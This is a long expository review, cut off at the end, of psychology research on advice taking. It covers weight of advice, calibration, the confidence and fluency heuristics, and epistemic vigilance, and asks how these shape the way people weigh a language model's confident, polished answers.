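# How the Fluency and Stated Confidence of Language-Model Advisors Shift Human Judgment

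## How researchers measure the influence of advice

Advice taking means revising a judgment after hearing someone else's opinion. Psychologists have studied it in experiments for decades, mostly with human advisors, and have found that people usually move part of the way toward the advice they hear. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now advise many people. They write fluently and can sound certain whether they are right or wrong. Researchers disagree about how much this style affects people's judgments. Some think people treat confidence and fluency as signs of accuracy and seldom check. Others think people keep track of which advisors are reliable and penalise confidence that an advisor has not earned. Still others think the content of advice influences people more than its style. To test these views, researchers need a way to measure influence.

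Suppose a man who is tiling a bathroom guesses that he needs 100 tiles. He gives a chatbot the measurements, and it answers that he needs 160, without a hedge (wording that signals uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but"). He orders 130. The answer influenced him, since he would otherwise have bought 100, but it did not fully persuade him. We can't tell from one order whether he would have bought 110 if the chatbot had sounded doubtful, or 160 if it had shown its working. An experiment can test this if it records what he believed before he saw the answer.

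### The judge-advisor system

Most researchers who study advice now use the judge-advisor system, a design that Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The "judge" is the person who makes the final decision, and the "advisor" is the person or system that gives advice. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, the design filled a gap between research on group decisions, which had mostly looked at groups of equal partners, and research on individual decisions, which left out other people.

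In each trial, the judge answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer, free to ignore the advice, adopt it or settle somewhere in between. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a typical experiment, in which 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. In the paper's sample trial, the judge first answered that the Suez Canal opened in 1905. On the second pass, the screen showed that answer next to the estimate of "advisor K", 1830. The computer drew the advisors' estimates at random from a pool of 50 that other students had given earlier. The students were not told the correct answers during the experiment, and each final estimate with a smaller than average error earned a small bonus, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

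Treffenstädt points out that in many studies of advice, the advisor is only a series of numbers generated by a computer or taken from earlier participants. The design is therefore easy to adapt to language models, since the experimenter needs only the text of the model's answer.

The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge covers when revising:

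weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the man with the tiles, the weight is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5, meaning he moved halfway from his first estimate to the advice. The weight is 0 if the judge keeps the first estimate and 1 if the judge fully adopts the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) point out in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* that the formula can be rearranged to give the final estimate as a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate. Here that is 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 100 = 130.

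The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced the man's estimate, not how much it should have. His weight is 0.5 whether the bathroom takes 155 tiles, in which case he should have listened more, or 105, in which case he should have listened much less.

### Egocentric discounting

In Yaniv's experiment the average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. On the Suez question, that weight would move an estimate from 1905 to about 1885. Other studies found similar figures. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to different levels on a judgment task, then replaced the feedback with advice. According to Yaniv, their participants shifted about 20–30% of the way toward the advice. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and found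 that people moved about one-third of the distance on average in estimation tasks.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attribute such results partly to egocentric discounting, in which people give advice less weight than its accuracy deserves because they favour their own first estimate. Treffenstädt, citing Bonaccio and Dalal's (2006) review, *Advice taking and decision-making*, ranks this discounting among the most robust findings in the field.

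A low weight alone does not prove egocentric discounting, because someone who knows the subject well should give a stranger's guess little weight. Researchers also need a benchmark for how much weight the advice deserved, and Yaniv used two. First, judges and advisors came from the same student population and were about equally accurate, with average errors of 56 and 50 years, so a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable. Second, Yaniv calculated the weight that would have brought the final estimate closest to the truth in each trial, and this averaged 0.44. By both benchmarks, the students gave the advice too little weight. The right weight for a language model's advice could be much higher if the model knows far more than its user, or much lower if it is guessing.

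Yaniv's students discounted advice but still got most of its benefit. Hearing one other opinion cut their average error from 56 years to 45. If they had given the advice 0.17 more weight on every trial, which is the gap between the actual and the best average weight, their remaining error would have fallen by only another 3–6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but cannot see the advisor's. This fits well with the finding that the better-informed half of the students, who presumably had more reasons to draw on, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest. A simpler explanation is that people wrongly believe their own opinions are better. The two explanations have different implications for chatbots, which often give their reasons without being asked. If hidden reasons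 cause the discounting, people should discount a chatbot's advice less when it explains itself.

Judges also care about more than accuracy. Harvey and Fischer found in *Taking advice* that even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people dislike refusing help outright. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, seemingly to share responsibility. It is unclear how far either motive applies when the advisor is software, so the one-third figure may not hold for chatbots.

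### Where the weight of advice misleads

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. If the chatbot had also said 100, a researcher could not have used the formula to measure its influence on the man's order. Advice very close to the first estimate can also distort the measure. If the chatbot had said 102 and the man had ordered 105 because tiles come in boxes of five, his weight of advice would be 2.5.

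A weight is above 1 when a judge overshoots the advice and negative when the judge moves away from it. Many researchers truncate these values. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, followed earlier studies in setting negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, and they note that such values usually make up less than 5% of cases. Truncation does little harm at that rate, but it can bias the result when advice has little effect. Suppose that people ignore the advice and their second guesses vary at random, half of them giving a weight of 0.2 and half −0.2. The true average is 0, but the truncated average is 0.1. Truncation also gives the same weight to a judge who moves away from the advice and one who ignores it, which is a problem for researchers studying whether people punish overconfidence.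 Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue that ratio formulas like this one pose several measurement problems and tie research to one experimental design. They propose using regression weights instead, which are estimated by fitting a statistical model to many trials together rather than by dividing separately on each trial.

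A more serious problem is that the weight changes with how far the advice is from the judge's own estimate. Yaniv found that well-informed judges gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was near their own estimate, 0.27 at a middling distance and 0.17 when it was far away. Less informed judges showed no clear pattern in that experiment. Similarly, when Yaniv and Milyavsky showed judges two, four or eight opinions in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, the judges largely disregarded the ones furthest from their own.

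Schultze and colleagues suspected that three categories of distance were too coarse to show the whole curve. They had students estimate distances between European capitals and set the advice anywhere from 5% to 75% away from each first estimate. The weight was also low for very near advice. When the advice was closest, judges kept their original number about 80% of the time. As the distance grew, the weight rose steeply and then declined slowly. But judges became more confident in their own estimates after seeing near advice, an effect that the weight of advice does not measure.

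So in chatbot studies, a difference in average weight between two advisors may not come from how they sound. A model that speaks confidently and gives more extreme answers could receive a lower average weight because of the extreme answers alone. The safest comparison keeps the number fixed and changes only the wording around it.

The design also requires participants to make a first guess, a step chatbot users can easily skip. Kämmer and colleagues describe several experiments in which people who had not made an initial estimate ended up closer to the advisor's than people who had. Someone who asks a chatbot a question before thinking about it may therefore rely on the answer more than judge-advisor experiments would suggest, and researchers cannot calculate the weight of advice without an initial estimate.

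Finally, an average can fail to describe any individual judge. If four of ten judges ignore the advice, one adopts it and five go exactly halfway, their mean weight is (4 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.35. The mean would be the same if all ten moved 35% of the way. Real data look more like the mixed group. Of the 450 trials in Yaniv's first experiment, 58% had a weight of about 0.3 or less, 20% fell in the middle and 22% were at about 0.7 or more. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three later data sets and found three peaks in each, one at 0, one at 1 and one in between.

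They deal with this using a two-stage "dual hurdle" model. The judge first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. The mean weight is the probability of adopting plus the probability of compromising times the average weight among compromisers, which for the ten judges above is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. Anything that shifts the mean must change at least one of these parts, and the model estimates them separately. Himmelstein and Budescu applied it to an earlier study in which people had given more weight to algorithms than to other people, and found that the difference came from the first stage. People were more likely to adopt the algorithm's number outright, but those who compromised did not move further toward it than toward a person's.

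In the 2026 meta-analysis *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied a great deal across studies and people, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised. The standard figure of about one-third thus combines several habits in proportions that differ between experiments. Those proportions can affect how a result is interpreted. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, which compared Chinese and German participants, the Chinese participants relied more on advice because they more often averaged it with their own judgment.

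### Questions with a choice of answers

Many questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether a contract clause is enforceable or whether to see a doctor, don't allow someone to move partway toward the advice. For such questions the simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice. Treffenstädt notes that agreement is a coarse measure because each question yields only a match or a mismatch, so a precise figure requires many questions. Agreement also includes answers that the judge would have given without the advice. Switching avoids this problem by measuring only the questions on which judge and advisor initially disagreed, as the share on which the judge changed to the advisor's answer.

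Neither measure shows whether the judge should have followed the advice, so researchers also separate the trials by whether the advice was correct. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

An invented example shows how much this separation matters. Ana, Ben and Cleo each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 64 right on their own. They then see advice from a chatbot that gets 80 right. Each person's initial answers differ from the chatbot's on 40 questions, and the chatbot gets 28 of these right and 12 wrong.

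| Judge | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | All switches | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 | 20 of 40 | 72 |
| Ben | 19 of 28 | 1 of 12 | 20 of 40 | 82 |
| Cleo | 28 of 28 | 12 of 12 | 40 of 40 | 80 |

Ana and Ben switch equally often, so by that measure the chatbot influences them equally. But Ana follows it half the time whether it is right or wrong. One can call this miscalibrated persuasiveness, because the chatbot's influence on her doesn't vary with its accuracy. Ben comes close to appropriate discounting, which means giving less weight only to advice that is less likely to be right. He is the only one of the three who does better than the chatbot. Cleo follows it every time and still does better than Ana, so a remedy that made Cleo respond to advice as Ana does would halve her overreliance but leave her worse off.

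Published rates of overreliance also depend on which questions the researcher counts. Ana switched to the chatbot's wrong answer on 6 of the 12 questions where they disagreed, or 50%. On 8 other questions, her first answer was the same wrong answer the chatbot gave. If those count as accepting wrong advice, her overreliance rate is 14 of 20, or 70%.

The type of question also seems to affect how people treat advice. Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence of egocentric discounting in choice tasks than in numerical estimates. In one study they cite, people forecasting whether a stock would rise or fall relied on advisors more than the advisors' track records justified. So even if people underuse advice when estimating numbers, they may not do so when a chatbot tells them which of two options to pick.

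### Calibration and discrimination

People can tell good advice from bad only if they have some evidence of its quality. That evidence may come from their own knowledge of the subject or from the advisor's stated confidence, meaning how sure the advisor says it is. Two separate properties determine how useful stated confidence is. Calibration is how closely it matches how often the advisor is right. Discrimination is how well a signal, or a person, separates right answers from wrong ones.

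Consider three imaginary chatbots that each answer the same 100 questions and get the same 75 right.

- The careful chatbot says "90% sure" on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right. It says "60% sure" on the other 50 and gets 30 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels, and its surer answers are better ones.
- The flat chatbot says "75% sure" every time. It is perfectly calibrated, since it is right 75% of the time, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to doubt.
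- The boastful chatbot sorts the questions exactly as the careful one does, but it says "99% sure" where it is right 90% of the time and "90% sure" where it is right 60% of the time. It overstates its accuracy by 9 points on one half and 30 on the other, or 19.5 on average.

A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The careful and boastful chatbots both score 0.70, while the flat one scores 0.50, which is no better than chance.

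Users who learned the boastful chatbot's habits could correct for them by treating "90% sure" as a reason for caution, but first-time users would have no way of knowing that the phrase indicates doubt. Experience would not help with the flat chatbot, because its wording never changes.

The concept of discrimination also applies to judges. When Ben disagreed with the advice, he switched to it 68% of the time if it was right and 8% of the time if it was wrong. Ana switched 50% of the time in both cases.

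### Confidence, fluency and justification

People would call an answer like the one about the tiles "convincing". That word lumps together three features of the answer, and an experimenter can change each of them while keeping the number at 160.

Stated confidence is the degree of certainty expressed in the advice, in words or numbers. "You definitely need 160" expresses more confidence than "I'm not sure, but perhaps 160". Fluency is how polished and easy to read a text is, apart from its content. "You need 160 tiles" is more fluent than "Tiles for the needing is 160", though both express the same certainty. Justification is the reasons or explanation given for a recommendation, such as that the walls measure 5.8 square metres, 25 tiles cover a square metre, and a tenth extra allows for breakages.

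In ordinary chatbot answers, an explanation makes the answer longer and usually comes in polished prose with few hedges. If people follow such an answer more often than a bare number such as "160", the reasons, the polish or the length may have persuaded them. Separating these effects requires an experiment that varies one feature and holds the others constant.

Justification also differs from the other two because the man can check it, which affects whether following it is a mistake. If he measures the wall and finds that it is smaller than 5.8 square metres, the explanation has helped him reject bad advice. With "definitely", he can only recall how often the chatbot has said it before and been wrong.

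## The view that confidence and polish work as shortcuts

The heuristic view is that people use an advisor's confidence and polish as shortcuts for judging accuracy. The argument runs as follows:

1. When judges decide, they cannot see how accurate the advice is.
2. They can easily see how confident and articulate the advisor is.
3. Among people, confidence and articulateness tend to go with competence.
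4. Judges therefore treat confidence and articulateness as signs of accuracy, and keep doing so with advisors for whom the link is weak or missing.

People can use these shortcuts without being foolish. A rule that works more often than not saves effort, and it does harm only when advice sounds better than it is.

### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for judging how accurate people are by how confident they sound. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace the idea to a mathematical model by Thomas and McFadyen (1995) and illustrate it with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and Ben knows nothing about either. If people generally sound as sure as their knowledge warrants, Ben does well to go along with Ava when she sounds surer, even if she never mentions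 her sister. The rule works only if speakers express their confidence honestly and both people want the same outcome. A used-car dealer who promises that a car has five good years left wants a sale, so the buyer has little reason to be swayed by his confidence.

Pulford and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of students. They paid both students most if both chose the right answer, half as much if both chose the same wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed. On each key trial, one student had strong evidence and the other weak, and neither could see the other's. In the first experiment, 56 students tried to match a police-style composite picture to one of nine faces. Students with strong evidence persuaded their partners on 61% of trials, and students with weak evidence did so on 32%. In a simpler task about the sizes of shapes, the figures were 86% and 8%. A third experiment found similar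 effects whether the pairs talked face to face or typed instant messages, so the heuristic does not depend on tone of voice or eye contact, which a text chatbot lacks.

The shortcut worked well in these experiments because the more confident partner usually had better evidence. But the researchers varied the evidence, and confidence changed with it. The students also described their pictures to each other in detail, so some of the persuasion may have come from what they said. Testing whether people follow unearned confidence requires advisors who differ in confidence but not in accuracy.

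In Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. According to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a release from Stone's own university, Wake Forest, the advisors judged 24 stocks and both were right about the same number. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. The preference appeared in all three experiments. In the third, the advisors' confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each had made.

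This preference could cost a client money. Suppose both advisors are right about 18 of the 24 stocks, but one always says "75% sure" and the other always says "95% sure". The client bets on every prediction, gets $1 for each correct one, and pays what each bet would be worth if the advisor's stated confidence were accurate. With the first advisor, the client pays 24 × $0.75 = $18 and gets $18 back. With the second, the client pays 24 × $0.95 = $22.80 and also gets $18 back, losing $4.80.

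Price and Stone also found signs that students who enjoy effortful thinking were more drawn to the overconfident advisor, which fits poorly with the view that the heuristic is mental laziness. However, the students chose between advisors and did not revise estimates of their own, so the experiments did not measure weight of advice. Pulford and colleagues add that such research has typically used imaginary scenarios with no money at stake.

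Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) studied judges who received advice from real people, and tested five possible predictors of whether a judge's answer matched the advisor's: the judge's trust in the advisor, the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, any prior relationship between the two, and the judge's power to set the advisor's pay. Trust and confidence both correlated with matching, but only confidence was significant in a stepwise regression, which selects predictors one at a time. The heuristic view predicts this result, because judges could hear the advisor's confidence but could not see the advisor's accuracy. Woo (2025), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, notes that the advisors' average confidence was about 10% higher than their average accuracy.

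The phrase "the only significant predictor" overstates this result. When two predictors overlap, stepwise regression can keep the slightly stronger one and drop the other, so trust may have mattered too. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) also point out that in early studies like this one, where advisors expressed their natural level of confidence, confidence was often correlated with accuracy. Judges who followed the more confident advisors may simply have been following the more accurate ones.

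Researchers still disagree about how closely confidence and accuracy are correlated. Woo describes a positive correlation, with people generally overconfident, while *Trust is a two-way street* (2025), a paper on what makes advisors persuasive, calls the relation "weak to nonexistent". Both describe advisors who overstate their confidence to persuade. In one set of studies Woo cites, two advisors competed for influence over the same person, and an advisor became more overconfident after that person chose the other one.

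When experimenters set an advisor's confidence themselves, its effect on persuasion can be small. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) reported that non-experts are more persuasive when they sound certain, and experts when they sound unsure. Løhre and colleagues (2024) repeated one of their experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people and did not find that pattern. According to FORRT's database of replications, certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations and non-experts by 0.10, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen reader of the confident expert would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the hesitant expert about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence made no difference.

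People also weigh confidence against other cues. In *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, Bonaccio varied the advisor's expertise, confidence and intentions together with the availability of other advisors. Expertise and intentions mattered most. So people may fall back on confidence when they know little else about an advisor. That could describe many chatbot users, who may know that a model is capable in general but not whether its expertise covers their question.

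### Ease of reading and polished delivery

The heuristic view also claims that people take fluency, or ease of understanding, as a sign of truth. The classic evidence comes from *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), in which 229 undergraduates judged the truth of 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easy ones true significantly more often than chance. The colour of a statement has no bearing on whether it is true, so the experiment separates the effect of ease of reading from that of content.

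But the colour effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a much larger effect on how true people think it is, about 0.49 in Dechêne and colleagues' (2010) meta-analysis of 70 studies. The colour effect also may not be reliable. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (2025) reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. After pooling these results with earlier ones, the paper concludes that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

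There is better evidence that people learn how to interpret ease of processing. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people trust easily processed statements because, in their experience, such statements tend to be true. If so, different experience should change the habit. Unkelbach tested this with a training phase that altered the link between ease and truth, and the usual effect reversed. This supports the claim that the shortcut is learned, and it means that people can unlearn it, at least with laboratory training.

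Experiments on lectures test the effect of eloquence more directly than experiments on coloured type. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired a distinguished-looking actor, named him Dr Myron L. Fox and introduced him as an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They wrote him a lecture full of contradictions, logical errors and references to unrelated topics, which he delivered with warmth and humour (Knight, 1977, *The Dr. Fox Effect*). According to the magazine *Significance*, one audience of psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference asked many questions and was satisfied with his replies. All three audiences that evaluated the lecture gave more favourable responses than unfavourable ones, and nobody recognised it as nonsense.

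The experiment is famous but weak. The audiences were small (11, 11 and 33 people, according to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a forum post about the recording), and no comparison group heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker, so the audiences may have been deferring to the invented credentials or being polite.

Williams and Ware (1976) varied how much content a lecture had, how expressively the lecturer delivered it, and whether students knew beforehand that they would take a test. When the delivery was flat, students gave lower ratings to the lecture with the least content. When it was expressive, Knight reports, their ratings reflected neither how much the lecture covered nor how much they had learned. This supports the heuristic view more strongly than the original hoax did, because it shows that polish can make people worse at distinguishing lectures by their content, not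 just raise every rating.

Polish can also mislead people about how much they have learned. Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) showed students a video of an instructor giving the same explanation either smoothly or haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version thought they had learned more, but test scores did not differ. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, later reported the same pattern. But *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, by Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), found that a fluent lecturer can also affect how much students learn. These studies had students judge lectures rather than act on advice, so they do not show that fluency changes decisions.

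### Why good prose once carried information

The economist Michael Spence's signalling model (1973) may explain why people learned to trust polish. Spence modelled education as a signal to employers, but the same logic applies to writing.

Suppose two programmers apply for a job that would earn either of them $200. A proposal tailored to the job raises an applicant's chance of being hired from 10% to 25%, so on average it is worth 0.15 × $200 = $30. The skilled programmer understands the task at once and can write such a proposal in $10 worth of time, while the unskilled one would need $50 worth. Only the skilled programmer finds it worthwhile, so an employer who sees a tailored proposal can infer skill, even if the job involves no writing. The inference depends on this difference in cost. If both programmers could write the proposal for $10, both would, and the employer would learn nothing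 from it. A language model has roughly this effect because it brings both costs close to zero.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this on coding jobs advertised on Freelancer.com, where employers hire workers for one-off tasks. An employer there gets around 60 applications within minutes, according to *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, published by the Tuck School of Business at Galdin's university. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. The bids they studied ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the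 job.

In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote proposals in one click. Among proposals written with the tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken workers less effort. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether hired workers would finish the job, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers could not judge ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

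Other research on hiring finds similar effects, though the size of the loss varies. Columbia Business School reports experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4–9%. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the improved letters did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

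This evidence strongly supports the claim that polish carries less information than it used to. It gives much less support to the claim that people still trust polish anyway, because employers on Freelancer.com largely stopped paying for it and better boilerplate did not persuade the recruiters. They lost a useful way to judge applicants rather than being misled by polish.

### From human advisors to language models

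Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that readers fall into a "Fluency Trap" by trusting fluent text as if it still took effort to produce, even when it comes from a system that can write falsehoods just as smoothly. In their study of 81 people, participants who had no help rated fluent fabrications 6.28 on average and true texts 5.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The participants clearly struggled to tell true from false. But the comparison did not include clumsily written fabrications, so it cannot show that fluency was the reason. People who know nothing about a topic might do equally badly with clumsy ones.

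The heuristic view therefore applies to language models only under further assumptions. One is that people interpret a chatbot's "definitely" as they would a person's. The instant-messaging experiment shows that confidence can persuade in writing, but those students knew that their partner was a human with real evidence. Users must also think that the chatbot has no motive to bluff. Someone who suspects it of trying to sell them something is in the same position as the used-car buyer.

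The view also assumes that polish is a weaker sign of accuracy in a model than in a person. This is plausible when comparing answers from one model, because if they are all equally well written, a reader cannot use the writing to tell which are wrong. It is less obvious when comparing models, since a newer model might be both more fluent and more accurate than an older one. A user could then have good reason to prefer the more fluent model but still be mistaken in believing a particular answer because it reads well.

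Finally, the view requires people to keep using confidence and polish as shortcuts even as they gain experience. Unkelbach's participants reversed this habit after training, employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within a few years, and in some studies advisors lose influence once people discover that the advisors were overconfident. But those employers could compare dozens of proposals and later see whether the worker had finished the job. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is enforceable typically sees one answer and may never find out whether it was right.

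## The view that people check their advisors

People who learn that an advisor was wrong often trust that advisor less the next time. The vigilance view is that people generally keep track of their advisors in this way, so an advisor who shows unearned confidence may persuade them at first but loses influence later.

### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Their argument rests more on the risk of dishonesty than on the risk of error. Other people are mistaken about as often as we are and know things we don't, so if honest error were the only risk, we could benefit from believing them blindly. But speakers have their own interests and gain by saying whatever produces the effect they want, true or false, while listeners normally gain only from the truth.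 Because people still rely on communication constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must sort good information from bad well enough to benefit overall. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013), Sperber adds that this sorting does much to keep speakers honest.

Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians pass close to strangers without fear, but they monitor, mostly unconsciously, where everyone is heading. They pay more attention when someone looks careless or aggressive.

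Listeners can check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning. They can also check whether a claim fits what they already believe. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Almost nobody qualifies that young, so you must doubt either Lucy's claim or your belief that Gil is a doctor. This check takes little extra effort, because understanding the sentence already brings the relevant beliefs to mind. If the speaker gives reasons, listeners can evaluate those too. Mercier, in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, treats reasoning as a way to justify beliefs and evaluate other people's justifications. If so, good reasons should persuade people more than bad ones that sound equally polished.

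Some psychologists think people believe what they hear by default. In an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When a distraction interrupted the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

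Sperber and colleagues also concede that careful tracking takes effort and that people often settle for general impressions. They cite a study in which people who saw a face for a tenth of a second gave trustworthiness ratings close to those of people who had unlimited time. The vigilance view therefore allows for shortcuts, and differs from the heuristic view mainly in predicting that people will drop them once they have evidence about the advisor.

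### Confident witnesses who make mistakes

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* by asking college students to assess witnesses in invented legal cases. In one case, described in *The Psychologist*, a confident witness and an unconfident one testified about a car accident. The students at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident one more credible.

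A listener can learn more about a witness from a confident mistake than from a hesitant one. Suppose the listener thinks the witness is equally likely to be careful or boastful. When they say "certain", careful witnesses are right 95% of the time and boastful ones only 60% of the time. If the witness says "certain" and is wrong, the chance that she is boastful rises from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If she had said "I think", both types might have been wrong equally often, and the mistake would not have helped the listener tell which type she was.

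In a follow-up with two opposing witnesses, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They propose that people presume an advisor's confidence is justified until they have evidence about it, and then judge the advisor by calibration. Calibration seems harder to use than either cue alone. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds used both confidence and accuracy to judge who was credible, but only adults judged poorly calibrated people less credible.

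These experiments made the errors impossible to miss, and they measured credibility rather than how far anyone followed advice.

### When checking is free, impossible or costly

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 184 people estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisors were about 95% sure on average and others about 30% sure. On the first five photographs, each advisor was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

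Advisors who were confident and wrong got the lowest credibility ratings, averaging 2.23, compared with 2.84 for those who were unsure and wrong. On five later photographs, where the advice came without a confidence level, participants gave a weight of 0.84 to advisors who had been right and 0.54 to those who had been wrong, but how confident the advisor had been made no significant difference. All of the later advice was correct, so giving it less weight made participants' answers less accurate.

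In a second experiment, 377 people either got free feedback on the advisor's accuracy, got no feedback, or could buy it. With free feedback, they again gave more weight to accurate advisors than to inaccurate ones (0.82 versus 0.53), and confidence had no significant effect. Without feedback, accuracy had no effect, and they gave confident advisors a weight of 0.93 and unsure ones 0.60. Both views predict this result, since people might be using a shortcut or assuming the confidence is justified until they learn otherwise.

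The views differ on what people do when they have to pay for feedback. Participants could earn up to two lottery tickets per photograph, and feedback on one photograph cost one ticket. They bought it only 22% of the time, and confident advisors again had more influence than unsure ones (0.77 versus 0.54). Feedback arrived after the final estimate and could help only with later photographs, so declining it was not necessarily lazy. But participants also checked the wrong advisors. People who are about to follow advice closely have more to gain from checking it, yet 35% of participants with a confident advisor bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one.

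The students in Price and Stone's experiments, however, preferred an overconfident financial advisor even though they saw how the stocks performed. Sah and colleagues point out that those students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, which may explain their preference. The advisor also overstated by only about 15 percentage points, which the students may not have noticed, so people may punish flagrant overconfidence but miss moderate overconfidence.

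### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

Many experiments have found that people prefer confident advisors, although people who value calibration should welcome an advisor who admits real uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, argue that such experiments confuse an advisor's doubt about their own judgment ("I'm not sure, but you need 160 tiles") with uncertainty about the answer ("You need between 150 and 170 tiles"), which an advisor can express with complete confidence.

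In 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. They judged advisors less favourably for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was "more likely" than another. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then let participants choose between their own forecast and the advisor's. In all but one of those studies, participants chose the advisor's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true value), though the difference was not always statistically significant.

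So advisors can be honest about uncertainty without losing influence. This counts against a simple version of the heuristic view, in which people always prefer the most certain answer. It is weaker evidence for vigilance, because people may find a range persuasive just because it looks expert, even if they don't check whether its width is right.

Woo looked for a subtler kind of vigilance, attention to how advisors word their confidence. People tend to say "80% sure" about knowledge and "an 80% chance" about luck, so an advisor who uses the right phrase shows some understanding of the problem. Across five experiments, participants paid limited attention to whether the phrase fitted.

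### Learning about an advisor without the right answers

Judges who never learn the correct answer can still learn something from how often an advisor agrees with them. On a question with two options, if judge and advisor err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

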